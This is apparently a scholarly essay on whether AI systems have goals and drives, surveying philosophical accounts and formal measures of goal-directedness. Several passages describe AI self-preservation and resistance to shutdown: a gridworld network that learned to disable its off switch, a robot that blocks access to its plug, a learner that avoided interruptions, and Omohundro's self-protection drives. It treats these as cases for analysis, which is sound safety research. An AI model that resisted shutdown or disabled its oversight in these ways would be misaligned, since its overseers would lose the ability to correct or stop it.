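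Even a successful prediction may fit several combinations of belief and desire. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that people can work out what a dog believes from what it does, because they are fairly sure that dogs mainly want to feed, flee, fight and mate. With a language model, they are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals. Suppose a robot blocks the door to the room that contains its plug. It may want to stay on and believe that the visitor has come to unplug it, or it may want to keep the visitor safe and believe that the floor is wet. An experimenter could separate these explanations by convincing the robot that the visitor is an electrician who has come to install a backup power supply. The robot should then open the door if it wants to stay on, but keep blocking it if it is worried about the floor.

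Predictions are least reliable in conditions that nobody has observed, and warnings about advanced AI usually concern such conditions. In the discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, one participant accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency but argues that claims about AI risk also need facts about how a system works or how its training shaped it. A partial reply in the same discussion is to accept an attribution only if it predicts behaviour in new kinds of situation, though an attribution that did so would probably have to match the real causes of the behaviour quite closely.

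### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head through one gap in the railings after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually get quicker. He could therefore explain the behaviour without assuming, as a visitor might have, that Tony understood latches. In 1894 he laid down the rule now called Morgan's canon: psychologists should not explain an action by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it.

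Morgan's canon counts against many attributions of goals to machines. In Leike and colleagues' gridworld, a small network learned to step on the button that disabled its off switch. We don't need to attribute a concept of a switch to the network, because the rewards it received in training explain each step. The intentional stance can lead to the same conclusion in such a case. Someone who knows the wiring of Braitenberg's light-avoiding vehicle predicts its movements, including its collisions with lamps, better than someone who thinks of it as a coward.

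One reflex is a simpler explanation than a goal, but when the behaviour is more varied, fifty reflexes may not be. Connecting ten kinds of threat directly to five protective responses takes fifty links, by Neal Miller's arithmetic, while connecting them through one internal state takes fifteen. If all the responses rise and fall together, Morgan's canon arguably favours a protective drive over a collection of reflexes, but it still gives no reason to add a goal.

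Morgan later clarified that explaining behaviour by a higher process is acceptable when there is independent evidence that the animal has that process. For the chess robot, the code that compares possible futures is evidence of that kind. Ranking processes as lower or higher also makes more sense for animals, where psychologists can compare species, than for machines. A programmer can write a simple search through possible futures in a few dozen lines, while a network that merely reacts may have billions of parameters. There is therefore no general reason to treat deliberation as the more complex explanation of a machine's behaviour, and an engineer who can inspect the program can check for it directly instead of relying on Morgan's rule.

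### From prediction to possession

A sceptic can accept all the predictions and still deny that the robot has a drive or a goal. Dennett described two views that bear on this dispute. For a realist, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can often guess from the symptoms. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent, where no hidden fact could overrule a good enough record of performances. An interpretationist will therefore accept that a system has the states that best predict its behaviour, while a realist will want a further argument that it has them.

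*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps necessary to explain its behaviour, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects this inference. It treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, so claims about intentionality in AI need independent support.

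Successful prediction is surely some evidence for attributing a drive or goal, but how much depends on the alternative explanations. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for more than a thousand years with models that put the Earth at the centre. Similarly, if an attribution predicts behaviour better than a list of reflexes but has no other advantage, the evidence for it is weak. It should also predict behaviour better than learned habit does and, for a language model, better than the hypothesis that the model is playing a character.

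The interpretationist can answer that the comparison with astronomy is misleading. Planets have positions whatever anyone predicts, but wanting something may just be behaving in the right way across a wide enough range of situations. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this view to language agents, which combine a language model with a written record of observations and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An interpreter could recognise this desire from what the agent did, without knowing anything about its internal structure. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) also took an interpretationist approach to what ChatGPT wants.

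Arbel and colleagues use words like "want" for AI agents in a sense they call "purely behaviorist", without suggesting that an agent is afraid of failing or satisfied when it succeeds. They need such words because they propose that the law should act on AI agents directly. They suggest doing this through a kind of corporation that AI systems run and humans own, which would lose money and computing power if the systems running it caused harm.

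This sense of "want" is more demanding than it sounds, because a fine can deter an agent only if the agent connects what it does with what it will lose. The laptop's cooling circuit would go on slowing the processor whatever the fine, and an agent acting from habit would change only after paying a few fines. The proposal therefore works best for agents that foresee consequences, even though Arbel and colleagues do without "any peeking inside the black box". The proposal does not require a drive in the psychologists' sense, since an agent could respond to fines without any state that builds up as its money runs out.

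### An internal state that stands for the goal

Representational realists think that a system has a goal only if something inside it stands for that goal. Their best argument compares two machines that behave alike. Suppose engineers build a table of what the chess robot would do after every possible sequence of inputs. With ten possible inputs at each step, sequences of twenty steps would need 10²⁰ entries. A second robot that looked up its actions in this table would guard its plug exactly as the first one does, and we could predict both equally well by taking the intentional stance. But only the first robot compares futures in which it is on with futures in which it is off. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue that intelligence depends on more than behaviour.

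The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a table on an interesting scale. Dennett argued that when the intentional strategy works reliably for a real system, people will be able to interpret its internal states as representations, and that there is no single point at which an improved thermostat starts to have them. The realist can accept this and still disagree about what makes the attribution true. The realist holds that having the goal consists in having those internal states, whereas Dennett takes them to explain how the system produces its behaviour.

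The realist also needs an account of when a state represents something. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Roughly, on informational accounts, a state represents something because it carries information about it; on causal accounts, because the thing causes it; on structural accounts, because relations among the system's states mirror relations in the world; and on teleosemantic accounts, because the state has the job of indicating it. The choice of account matters for attributing self-protection. A sensor reading that rises whenever someone approaches the plug carries information about people, but on a teleosemantic account it represents them only if its job is to indicate them.

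Goldstein and Levinstein also examine dispositions to act, because a system can represent a threat without wanting to avoid it. A state inside the robot that tracks whether someone is about to unplug it might be a belief, a desire or neither. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses a method that classifies a language model's internal state as a belief, desire or intention by the role it plays. It concludes, as its title indicates, that looking inside the model is not enough without evidence from behaviour. An experimenter could artificially strengthen the robot's state and see whether the robot guards the plug harder, and whether it tries something else when guarding is impossible. If the robot only reports more confidently that someone is coming, the state looks like a belief.

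It is easier to test which beliefs explain a language agent's behaviour because its memories consist of sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory with the right content. If an agent is planning a party, an experimenter could delete the sentence about the party and see whether the planning stops. If it continues, the sentence was at most part of the explanation.

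Some philosophers think agency requires more than a stored goal. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. The chess robot has this ability, but a vacuum cleaner does not need it to store its charger's location and steer there.

### What learning gave the system to do

Butlin looks to a system's history to determine whether it has goals. He first separates goals from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured pumping in earlier hearts. It can perform this function well or badly, but it has no goals.

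Butlin thinks that AlexNet, a neural network that labels pictures, is in the same position as the heart. During training it received a picture, assigned a probability to each possible label, received the correct label and adjusted itself. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow. A reinforcement learner can learn to act for the sake of what follows. In a video game, for example, a move that scores no points may lead to a place where many can be scored, and Q-learning passes credit back from the later points to the earlier move.

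On his account, a system is an agent, and so has goals, only if it meets two conditions. First, it must respond differently to different inputs, partly as a result of learning. Second, the process that shaped its responses must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

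The network that learned to disable its off switch meets both conditions. Walking over the button took four extra steps, and the network learned to do it because of what happened afterwards. It would still count as an agent if its weights no longer changed, because its moves would still result from that kind of learning. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy the first by showing it grids and correcting it whenever it picks a different move. The copy also walks over the button, but Butlin would deny that it is an agent, because its training did not depend on where its moves led. An observer could predict both networks equally well by attributing the same goal to them, but if Butlin is right, the copy does not have that goal.

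The chess robot fails Butlin's test if its builders supplied its model of the world, because Butlin excludes systems that plan without having learned anything. So the robot may have no goals even though it deliberates, while the small network that only reacts to the grid has one. Butlin accepts a similar result for "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would behave like an agent but would not immediately be one.

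Butlin's account excludes the chess robot because of its learning requirement, which is the part he defends least. He took the requirement from the philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Dennett had asked why evolution or design could not play the same role as learning. Butlin replies that thermostats and plants would then count as agents, and that agents should have some independence from what their designers knew. He admits that there is more to say, but assumes the requirement so that he can concentrate on other matters.

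A stronger defence is that the learner and its copy would behave differently if someone moved the button and training resumed. The learner would try other routes and keep whichever worked, while the copy would need new examples to imitate. Their histories also determine what counts as failure for each. If a fault makes both stop short of the button, the learner does worse at getting reward, which is what its training promoted, while the copy only does worse at imitating the learner.

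### Goals that come from having to stay alive

The philosopher Hans Jonas and enactive writers such as Xabier Barandiaran and Ezequiel Di Paolo hold that only a precarious system that maintains itself has ends of its own. A bacterium soon ceases to exist if it stops taking in material and rebuilding its parts, whereas a thermostat still exists when it is unplugged. What happens to the bacterium therefore matters by a standard that comes from its own way of existing.

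The enactive view reverses the order in Omohundro's argument, where self-protection follows from having a goal. On this view, a bacterium can have goals only because it has to keep itself going. The view also has a good answer to the puzzle about the seventeen copies. Unlike software, an organism produces and maintains the boundary between itself and everything else, so an observer does not have to decide what would count as its survival.

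In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) draw partly on enactive ideas to argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency. A bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive, while an AI system optimises an outcome that someone else specified, and a language model does not learn from what happens to it after training. They call the goal-directedness of such systems "more apparent than real", but allow that a future system might have basic agency without being conscious.

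The complaints about outside origin and learning are weaker than the point about precariousness. Natural selection gave the bacterium its way of surviving much as engineers gave the machine its objective, so an outside origin cannot be the whole difference between them. The complaint about learning does not apply to a robot that is still in training, like the Sarsa robot that learned to avoid interruptions. Precariousness does separate the bacterium from robots and language models, which do not have to rebuild themselves to go on existing.

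An engineer could make the battery robot more like an organism by keeping its program in a memory that a flat battery would erase. The robot's existence would then depend on its own success in finding a charger. An enactive writer could answer that the robot still would not make its own parts. But it is hard to see why making its own parts should give a system ends if having to act to stay in existence does not.

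Human goals pose a different problem for the enactive view, because some have nothing to do with staying alive and others, such as a hunger striker's, threaten it. Enactive writers can reply that such goals arise only in creatures that first had to keep themselves alive. That may be true of every creature so far, but it does not show that goals cannot arise in some other way.

### Drives without goals, and goals without drives

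The accounts conflict about goals even when everyone agrees on what a system does and how it works. The table shows what each account implies for three cases.

| Account | Fly disturbed by passing shadows | Chess robot with a ready-made model | Network that learned to disable its off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | Safety, if this predicts more than a list of reflexes does | Winning, with staying on as a means | Finishing the course, if it also copes with changed grids |
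| Representational | None shown | Winning, with staying on as a means | None shown |
| Learning history | None in an innate response, which has only a function | None | Reward, with disabling the switch as a means |
| Enactive | Staying alive | None of its own | None of its own |

These accounts conflict much less over drives in the psychologists' sense. An interpretationist can accept the fly's persistent internal state as a drive because it improves predictions. A representational realist can accept it because a drive need not represent what would satisfy it, just as a hungry newborn cries without having any idea of milk. In Butlin's terms, natural selection could have given the state the function of keeping the fly wary, even if the fly has no goal of safety. An enactive writer can accept it because it helps a living thing stay alive.

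All four could also agree that the chess robot and the network lack such a drive. They would disagree about the battery robot. It has a drive in Hull's sense, but an enactive writer could object that the need behind that drive belongs to the designer, not the robot. Leaving that objection aside, researchers can test for a drive by finding the internal variable, changing it and watching whether several behaviours change together. They have to decide what having a goal requires before they can test for one.

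Omohundro's sense of "drive" depends on that decision, because his claim is about systems that have goals. If the chess robot has none, it is not an example of his thesis, however strongly it resists being unplugged, but it is no safer as a result. Dung describes agency as having five dimensions, and he thinks that at least four of them bear on whether an AI system might dangerously seek power: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world without human help, and long-term planning. He counts planning towards agency only if the system has learned how means lead to ends. For safety, whether the robot can plan matters much more than how it acquired that knowledge.

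## Measuring whether a system has a goal

On Dennett's view, an observer can credit a system with a goal when this helps to predict its behaviour, but the observer still has to decide how good the prediction must be and what to compare it with. Computer scientists at DeepMind and several British universities have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Their tests do not require a system to deliberate, so they apply to a reflex as well as to the chess robot.

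### An agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a trajectory, which is the record of what a system sensed and did. On one explanation the system is a device that follows an input-output rule. On the other it is an agent that takes the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

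P(agent | trajectory) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the probability of the system's actions if it is an agent, and *D* is their probability if it is a device. *G* is an average over the possible goals and error rates, and *D* is an average over the possible rules. Averaging penalises an explanation that could have fitted almost anything, because it gives each particular trajectory only a small probability.

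Orseau and colleagues tested whether the movements of a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons were better explained by treating it as a device or as an agent. The device explanation was that the triangle followed a rule for reacting to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The agent explanation was that its goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 100 million times as probable. The triangle did not have to be efficient to count as an agent, and it still did when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

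This test can credit a goal to a system that only reacts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well without searching through future moves. The test would credit this network with a goal because a description of its weights would be far longer than "it wants to win at Go". A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

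Orseau and colleagues' method classified the triangle as a device when it followed the walls. A spectator might have said that it wanted to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals the researchers supplied. They call their probabilities subjective because an observer with other candidate explanations or background knowledge would calculate different ones.

### Changing what an action does

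Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does, so it might mistake a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe for an agent. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

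In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, going left becomes the better choice, with the same 0.7 probability of getting the cheese. The mouse counts as an agent if it switches to going left once it has had a chance to learn about the change.

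The same method can separate final from instrumental goals. If the experimenter hands out cheese wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that cared about its position only as a way to get cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. The equivalent for the chess robot is a perfect copy that takes over whenever someone unplugs the robot, and whose wins count as the robot's own. A robot that wanted to stay on only for the sake of chess would then stop caring how well its guarding works.

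Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after any learning has settled. A habit-trained rat could therefore pass their test if it were allowed to keep pressing the lever until it learned that the lever now produced something unpleasant. A network whose weights no longer change generally fails. The small network that learned to disable its off switch would presumably keep walking to the button after someone disconnected the button. Butlin, by contrast, counts such a network as an agent because of how it learned.

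### Scoring a choice between safety and danger

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The observer chooses a utility function and works out how an agent would behave if it favoured options with higher utility to some degree but was otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this model predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

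Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a safe path and an unsafe one, and the observer wants to know whether it has the goal of safety. Let the safe path have a utility of 1 and the unsafe path 0. A noisy maximiser then takes the safe path with probability

P(safe) = *e*^β / (*e*^β + 1)

where β measures how reliably it picks the better option. With β at 0 it takes the safe path half the time, with β at about 2.2 it does so 90 per cent of the time, and as β grows the figure approaches 100 per cent. The observer uses whichever β predicts the robot best, which is the one that matches the robot's own frequency of safe choices. If that frequency is *p*, the score is

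*p* × ln(*p* / 0.5) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / 0.5)

Each logarithm compares the probability that the model gave to a choice with the 0.5 that a random guess would have given it.

| Share of safe choices | Calculation | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × ln 1 + 0.5 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 × ln 2 | 0.69 |

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat of evidence for a hypothesis means that the observations are *e* times, or about 2.7 times, as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. The outcome of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats, or one bit. Evidence adds up over repeated choices. If the robot makes nine safe choices out of ten, the total is 3.7 nats, so that record is about 40 times as probable under the noisy maximiser model as under coin-tossing.

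A robot that took the unsafe path every time would also score 0.69, because it would be just as unlikely to do that by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving worse-than-chance behaviour a negative score, but leave it out for simplicity.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy grid beside a cliff. An agent with the best possible policy scored 37.8 when its goal was a single square, but only about 17 to 21 when the goal was larger, because more policies would then succeed. For the same reason, a robot that stays intact in a padded room gives little evidence that it is trying to protect itself.

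A high score for staying on also doesn't show that a robot values staying on for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. Suppose guarding the plug has no drawback for the chess robot and helps it win only by keeping it on. Its choice to guard the plug must then score at least as high for staying on as for winning. Kenton's experiment with the copy could distinguish the two goals.

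### A reflex that flees shadows

Imagine a small animal that runs from every shadow. Some shadows belong to predators, and running is then the safe choice. Others belong to rocks where the animal could hide, and running leaves it in the open. Predators' shadows move and rocks' shadows don't. The animal's eyes register the difference, but its reflex ignores it. Its score for the goal of safety depends on which shadows an experimenter uses:

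| Shadows in the test | Flights that are safe | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| All from predators | 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% from predators, 10% from rocks | 90% | 0.37 |
| Half from each | 50% | 0 |
| All from rocks | 0% | 0.69, or −0.69 with the minus sign |

The reflex is identical in every row. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the conditions in which someone measured it.

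The result also depends on what the animal can sense. If it could not tell the two kinds of shadow apart, running would be its best response whenever predators cast more than half of the shadows. The score in the second row would then be 0.69 instead of 0.37. An experimenter therefore has to know what the animal can see before measuring its goals.

Orseau's method gives a similar pattern. Suppose safety is the only candidate goal, and the device has one response to moving shadows and another to still ones. If the animal runs from ten predators' shadows, both explanations fit equally well, so the odds stay even. If five of the ten shadows belong to rocks and it runs from those too, the odds are 77 to 1 that it is a device. A cleverer animal that ran from the predators and hid by the rocks would be classed as an agent, but only at odds of about 3 to 1, because a two-line rule describes its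 behaviour almost as well. This illustrates another of Kenton and colleagues' objections, that comparing description lengths helps little when a system has only a few simple behaviours to choose from.

Under Kenton's definition, whether an animal is an agent depends on how much of its history counts as part of the system. Suppose predators learn to wait wherever fleeing animals run. An animal with a fixed reflex keeps running, so it is not an agent. But if the change lasts for many generations, natural selection will probably favour animals that stay put. If the system includes this period of selection, its policy changes because the effects of running have changed, so the system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a thermostat rewired to cool a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with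 its design process is an agent.

*Discovering Agents* thus lets the observer decide where the system begins and ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every attribution of agency depends on such choices, and that the choices are arbitrary. That seems too strong, because the observer's purpose often settles the choice. Someone predicting whether the animal will survive a new predator tomorrow should leave natural selection out of the system, since selection cannot change the animal's reflex by then, but someone explaining why the species runs from shadows should include it.

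### Many goals for one behaviour

In most of these calculations, the observer proposes the goal. MacDermott and colleagues can also search automatically for the utility function that predicts best, but only among functions of variables the observer has chosen. If those variables include the system's own actions, every system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of doing whatever it does. The researchers conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If the variables leave out what the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

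More observation does not fully solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) points out that behaviour results from a goal combined with a planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions. With a suitable planner, any goal is compatible with any behaviour. A robot that guards its plug may want to stay on and be good at arranging it, may want to be switched off and choose the worst means every time, or may have no preference and carry out a fixed policy.

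Tests in more environments can narrow down the goals of a system that an observer already knows to be rational, but they cannot rule out a planner that consistently acts against its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations does not rule it out either, because a program that minimises the opposite of a goal is about as short as one that maximises the goal, and some absurd explanations of a system's behaviour are among the shortest of all. The observer therefore has to assume something about how rational the system is. For an engineered robot, the observer can often determine this from the code.

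Goals may also be hard to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, a robot that guards its plug could want to stay on, to stay on until tonight or to keep people out of the room. They also note that in a maze without cheese, nobody can distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that wanders at random. Nor can anyone tell whether a robot would protect itself by watching it when nobody threatens it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. But experimenters can separate many of these goals, for example by threatening to unplug the robot tomorrow instead of tonight. They cannot separate goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every possible test, but that difference does not matter for predicting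 what the robot will do.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give the same score to a chess robot and a giant table that lists the same moves. It would also give the same score to a reflex and a planner that both chose safety every time. The difference within each pair matters to anyone who thinks a goal must be an internal state.

### Scores for language models

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

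goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was inaccurate. The researchers also tested how well the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. Suppose random stacking gives an average of 15 centimetres, the model's measuring ability would allow 17, and it actually builds 16.5. It has achieved 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random stacking, so its score is 0.75.

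Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards something else. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not close the gap. These scores concern a goal that the researchers wrote into the prompt, whereas Omohundro's claim is about a goal that nobody assigned. To use the formula on self-protection, an experimenter would have to measure how well a model can protect something when told to, and then how much of that ability it uses to protect itself without being told.

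In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, found its way to a goal square, and also examined its internal representations. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Claude may have stepped on the button in Gallego's grid for a similar reason.

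Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of how it represented its own position and the goal's. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the goal based on incorrect positions. In the densest mazes, the figure was only 37.4 per cent.

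Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, fitted a noisy maximiser, much like MacDermott's, to the same model's moves. They estimated how much the model valued each position and used the estimates to predict its moves from positions they had left out of the fitting. With four possible moves, guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The predictions were right for 29.2 per cent of the moves the model made without reasoning first and 45.2 per cent of those it made after reasoning.

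These figures may be low partly because the fitted model looks only one step ahead. But the same method recovered the *best* moves much more successfully, which suggests that the language model had useful information that it did not always act on. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall anyway. A model that fails to protect itself may likewise have detected the threat, so its failure would not show whether it lacked the goal or just did not act on the information it had.

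## Bounded rationality and whose goal the behaviour serves

An insect doesn't need to work out why it should flee if natural selection has in effect already compared the alternatives. Omohundro built a mathematical model of how such a process shapes behaviour, which defines exactly what "as rational as possible" means for systems too limited to deliberate.

### Rationally-shaped systems

Omohundro's 2012 chapter, in the volume by Eden and colleagues, begins with the origins of limited systems. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape corporations to make profits, parents shape children to fit into society, and researchers shape AI systems to behave as the researchers want. A rationally shaped system is the best system a fully rational shaper could choose within some limit on computation.

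In the model, the system is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. At time *t* it is in state *x*ₜ and receives a sensation *S*ₜ. An action function *A* determines what it does in each state, and a transition function *T* determines which state comes next:

action at time *t* = *A*(*x*ₜ)

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*S*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

In a stimulus-response system, the state records only the latest sensation. More capable systems have states that also carry information about the past.

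The shaper has a utility function *U* and a set of probabilities *P* for what the system will sense, given how it acts. It can choose any pair of functions from a class *C*, which contains only automata within the limit. It chooses the pair that makes this sum largest:

Σ *U*(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) × *P*(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ | *A*(*x*₁), …, *A*(*x*ₙ))

The sum covers every possible sequence of sensations and is an expected utility like the one the chess robot calculates, except that the shaper uses it to compare whole designs rather than actions. Once the shaper has chosen a design, the system just runs it. Omohundro also lets *U* depend on the state of the world instead of on sensations, which suits engineering better because someone who builds a cleaning robot cares about the floor, not about what the robot's sensors register.

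The shaper's task can be much harder than the system's. Omohundro's grid agent receives one of nine inputs. If it can step in four directions or stay put, there are 5⁹ possible tables, or about two million. The shaper has to find the best of these, while the agent only looks up one entry at a time. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, apply the same approach to human psychology and warn against confusing the computation needed to find a good program with the computation needed to run it.

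### How the best design changes with computation

With almost no computation, the best system always does the same thing. Omohundro imagines a line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right, where an agent that always moves left needs no senses. With slightly more computation, the best system is a stimulus-response table like the grid agent's.

Learning is worthwhile when the system can find out something the shaper doesn't know. The standard example is a pair of levers that pay out at unknown rates. The best system tries both until it has enough evidence about which pays more, and then pulls only that one.

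Deliberation helps when the system might find itself in any of several complex environments and its memory cannot hold a complete table for each. It can store a compact model of each environment, work out which one it is in, then delete the other models and use the space to expand the one it needs. This helps because the system needs memory for every environment it might meet, but needs time only for the one it does meet.

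With still more computation, a system can model and improve parts of its own reasoning, which Omohundro calls meta-reasoning. A self-improving system can model all of its own behaviour and redesign itself completely. At the end of the sequence, a fully rational system always calculates the best action.

A later architecture in this sequence is not always better. Each is fully rational in some environments, and the grid agent would gain nothing from deliberating. Omohundro also expects diminishing returns, because the first increments of computation capture an environment's main structure and later ones only refine it. A shaper should stop adding computation when the resources needed for the next increment would outweigh its benefit. He uses this to explain why small-brained insects persist alongside mammals.

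### When a reflex is worth having

An animal that runs from shadows shows how the model works. Suppose that a shadow means a predator 30 per cent of the time, that capture costs 10 units and that fleeing costs 1 and always succeeds. Staying put under a shadow costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, so fleeing is better. Suppose also that a shadow falls on the animal in 20 per cent of moments, and that predators never arrive without one. With two possible inputs and two possible actions, the shaper has four tables to choose from:

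| Rule | Average cost per moment |
|---|---|
| Never flee | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Always flee | 1 |
| Flee only from shadows | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Flee only when there is no shadow | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |

The shaper has the animal flee only from shadows. But an animal with no senses can only always flee or never flee, and the shaper will have it never flee. A rationally shaped system can therefore lack self-protective behaviour altogether, which is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's claim that the drives apply "almost as strongly" to limited systems.

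More generally, a protective response is worth adding when

*f* × (*pV* − *c*) > *k*

where *f* is how often the warning sign appears, *p* is the chance that it signals danger, *V* is the loss that the response prevents, *c* is the cost of responding and *k* is the cost per moment of the necessary sense organs and circuits. Here the left side is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, so a simple eye is worth having if it costs less than 0.4. The terms in brackets are the same as in the chess robot's decision to guard its plug, except that the shaper does the weighing.

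An eye that could tell predators from harmless shadows would reduce the average loss to 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.06. The simple eye saves 0.4 and the better eye would save only another 0.14, which is consistent with the diminishing returns Omohundro describes. If the better eye requires an extra 0.2 in resources, more than it saves, the shaper will leave the animal running from harmless shadows.

Suppose a new predator creeps through the grass and casts no shadow. The grass rustles as it approaches, and a rustle means a predator 30 per cent of the time. The animal's table has no entry for rustling, so the animal stays where it is and loses 3 on average.

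A simple learner might do better. Suppose it moves a stored value a fifth of the way towards each result. One capture lowers the value of staying put during a rustle from 0 to −2, which is worse than the −1 for fleeing. If it survives that capture, it will flee from the next rustle. A deliberator that has seen another animal disappear after a rustle could include the new predator in its model, compare a loss of 3 from staying with a loss of 1 from fleeing, and flee the first time. If its model leaves the predator out, it will stay put like the reflex.

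### Whose utility function?

The *U* in the formula is the shaper's, and neither *A* nor *T* has to contain it. The shadow reflex consists of two entries, and neither includes capture, how much capture lowers *U*, or the 30 per cent chance of a predator. Those numbers explain why the reflex exists. If capture lowered *U* by only 2, staying put would lower it by 0.6 on average, and the shaper would have left the reflex out. But an animal that already has the reflex will flee no matter how much capture lowers *U*. The model therefore explains the fleeing without showing that the animal has the goal of surviving.

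For real insects, the goal probably belongs to no one. Natural selection assigns no probabilities and foresees nothing. Calling it a fully rational shaper is shorthand for saying that animals with worse responses left fewer descendants. Omohundro himself notes that an effective shaper can be computationally simpler than the systems it shapes. An escape reflex can therefore have a function, as Butlin says a heart does, without serving a goal of the insect or of anything else.

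An agent protects itself only as far as this serves the utility of whatever shaped it. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because natural selection favoured defending the colony over preserving the worker. Engineers can have similar priorities, and they built the interceptors of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system, to blow up. Omohundro (2013) discusses this system in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*. Its control system has to weigh the harm that an incoming missile would do against the cost of stopping it, which takes two interceptors at $50,000 each.

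Predictions about AI drives depend on who or what shapes the systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire instinctive drives for self-preservation. *The Selfish Machine* replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Developers who keep only the models that accept interruption are also practising selection, but they aren't selecting for survival instincts. Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) makes an argument that doesn't depend on competition among machines. It argues that designers will want systems that act approximately rationally, and that rational systems have drives towards self-protection. But a designer can get approximately rational behaviour from a good lookup table. The drives would follow from the system's own goals only if the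 designer built a system that has goals.

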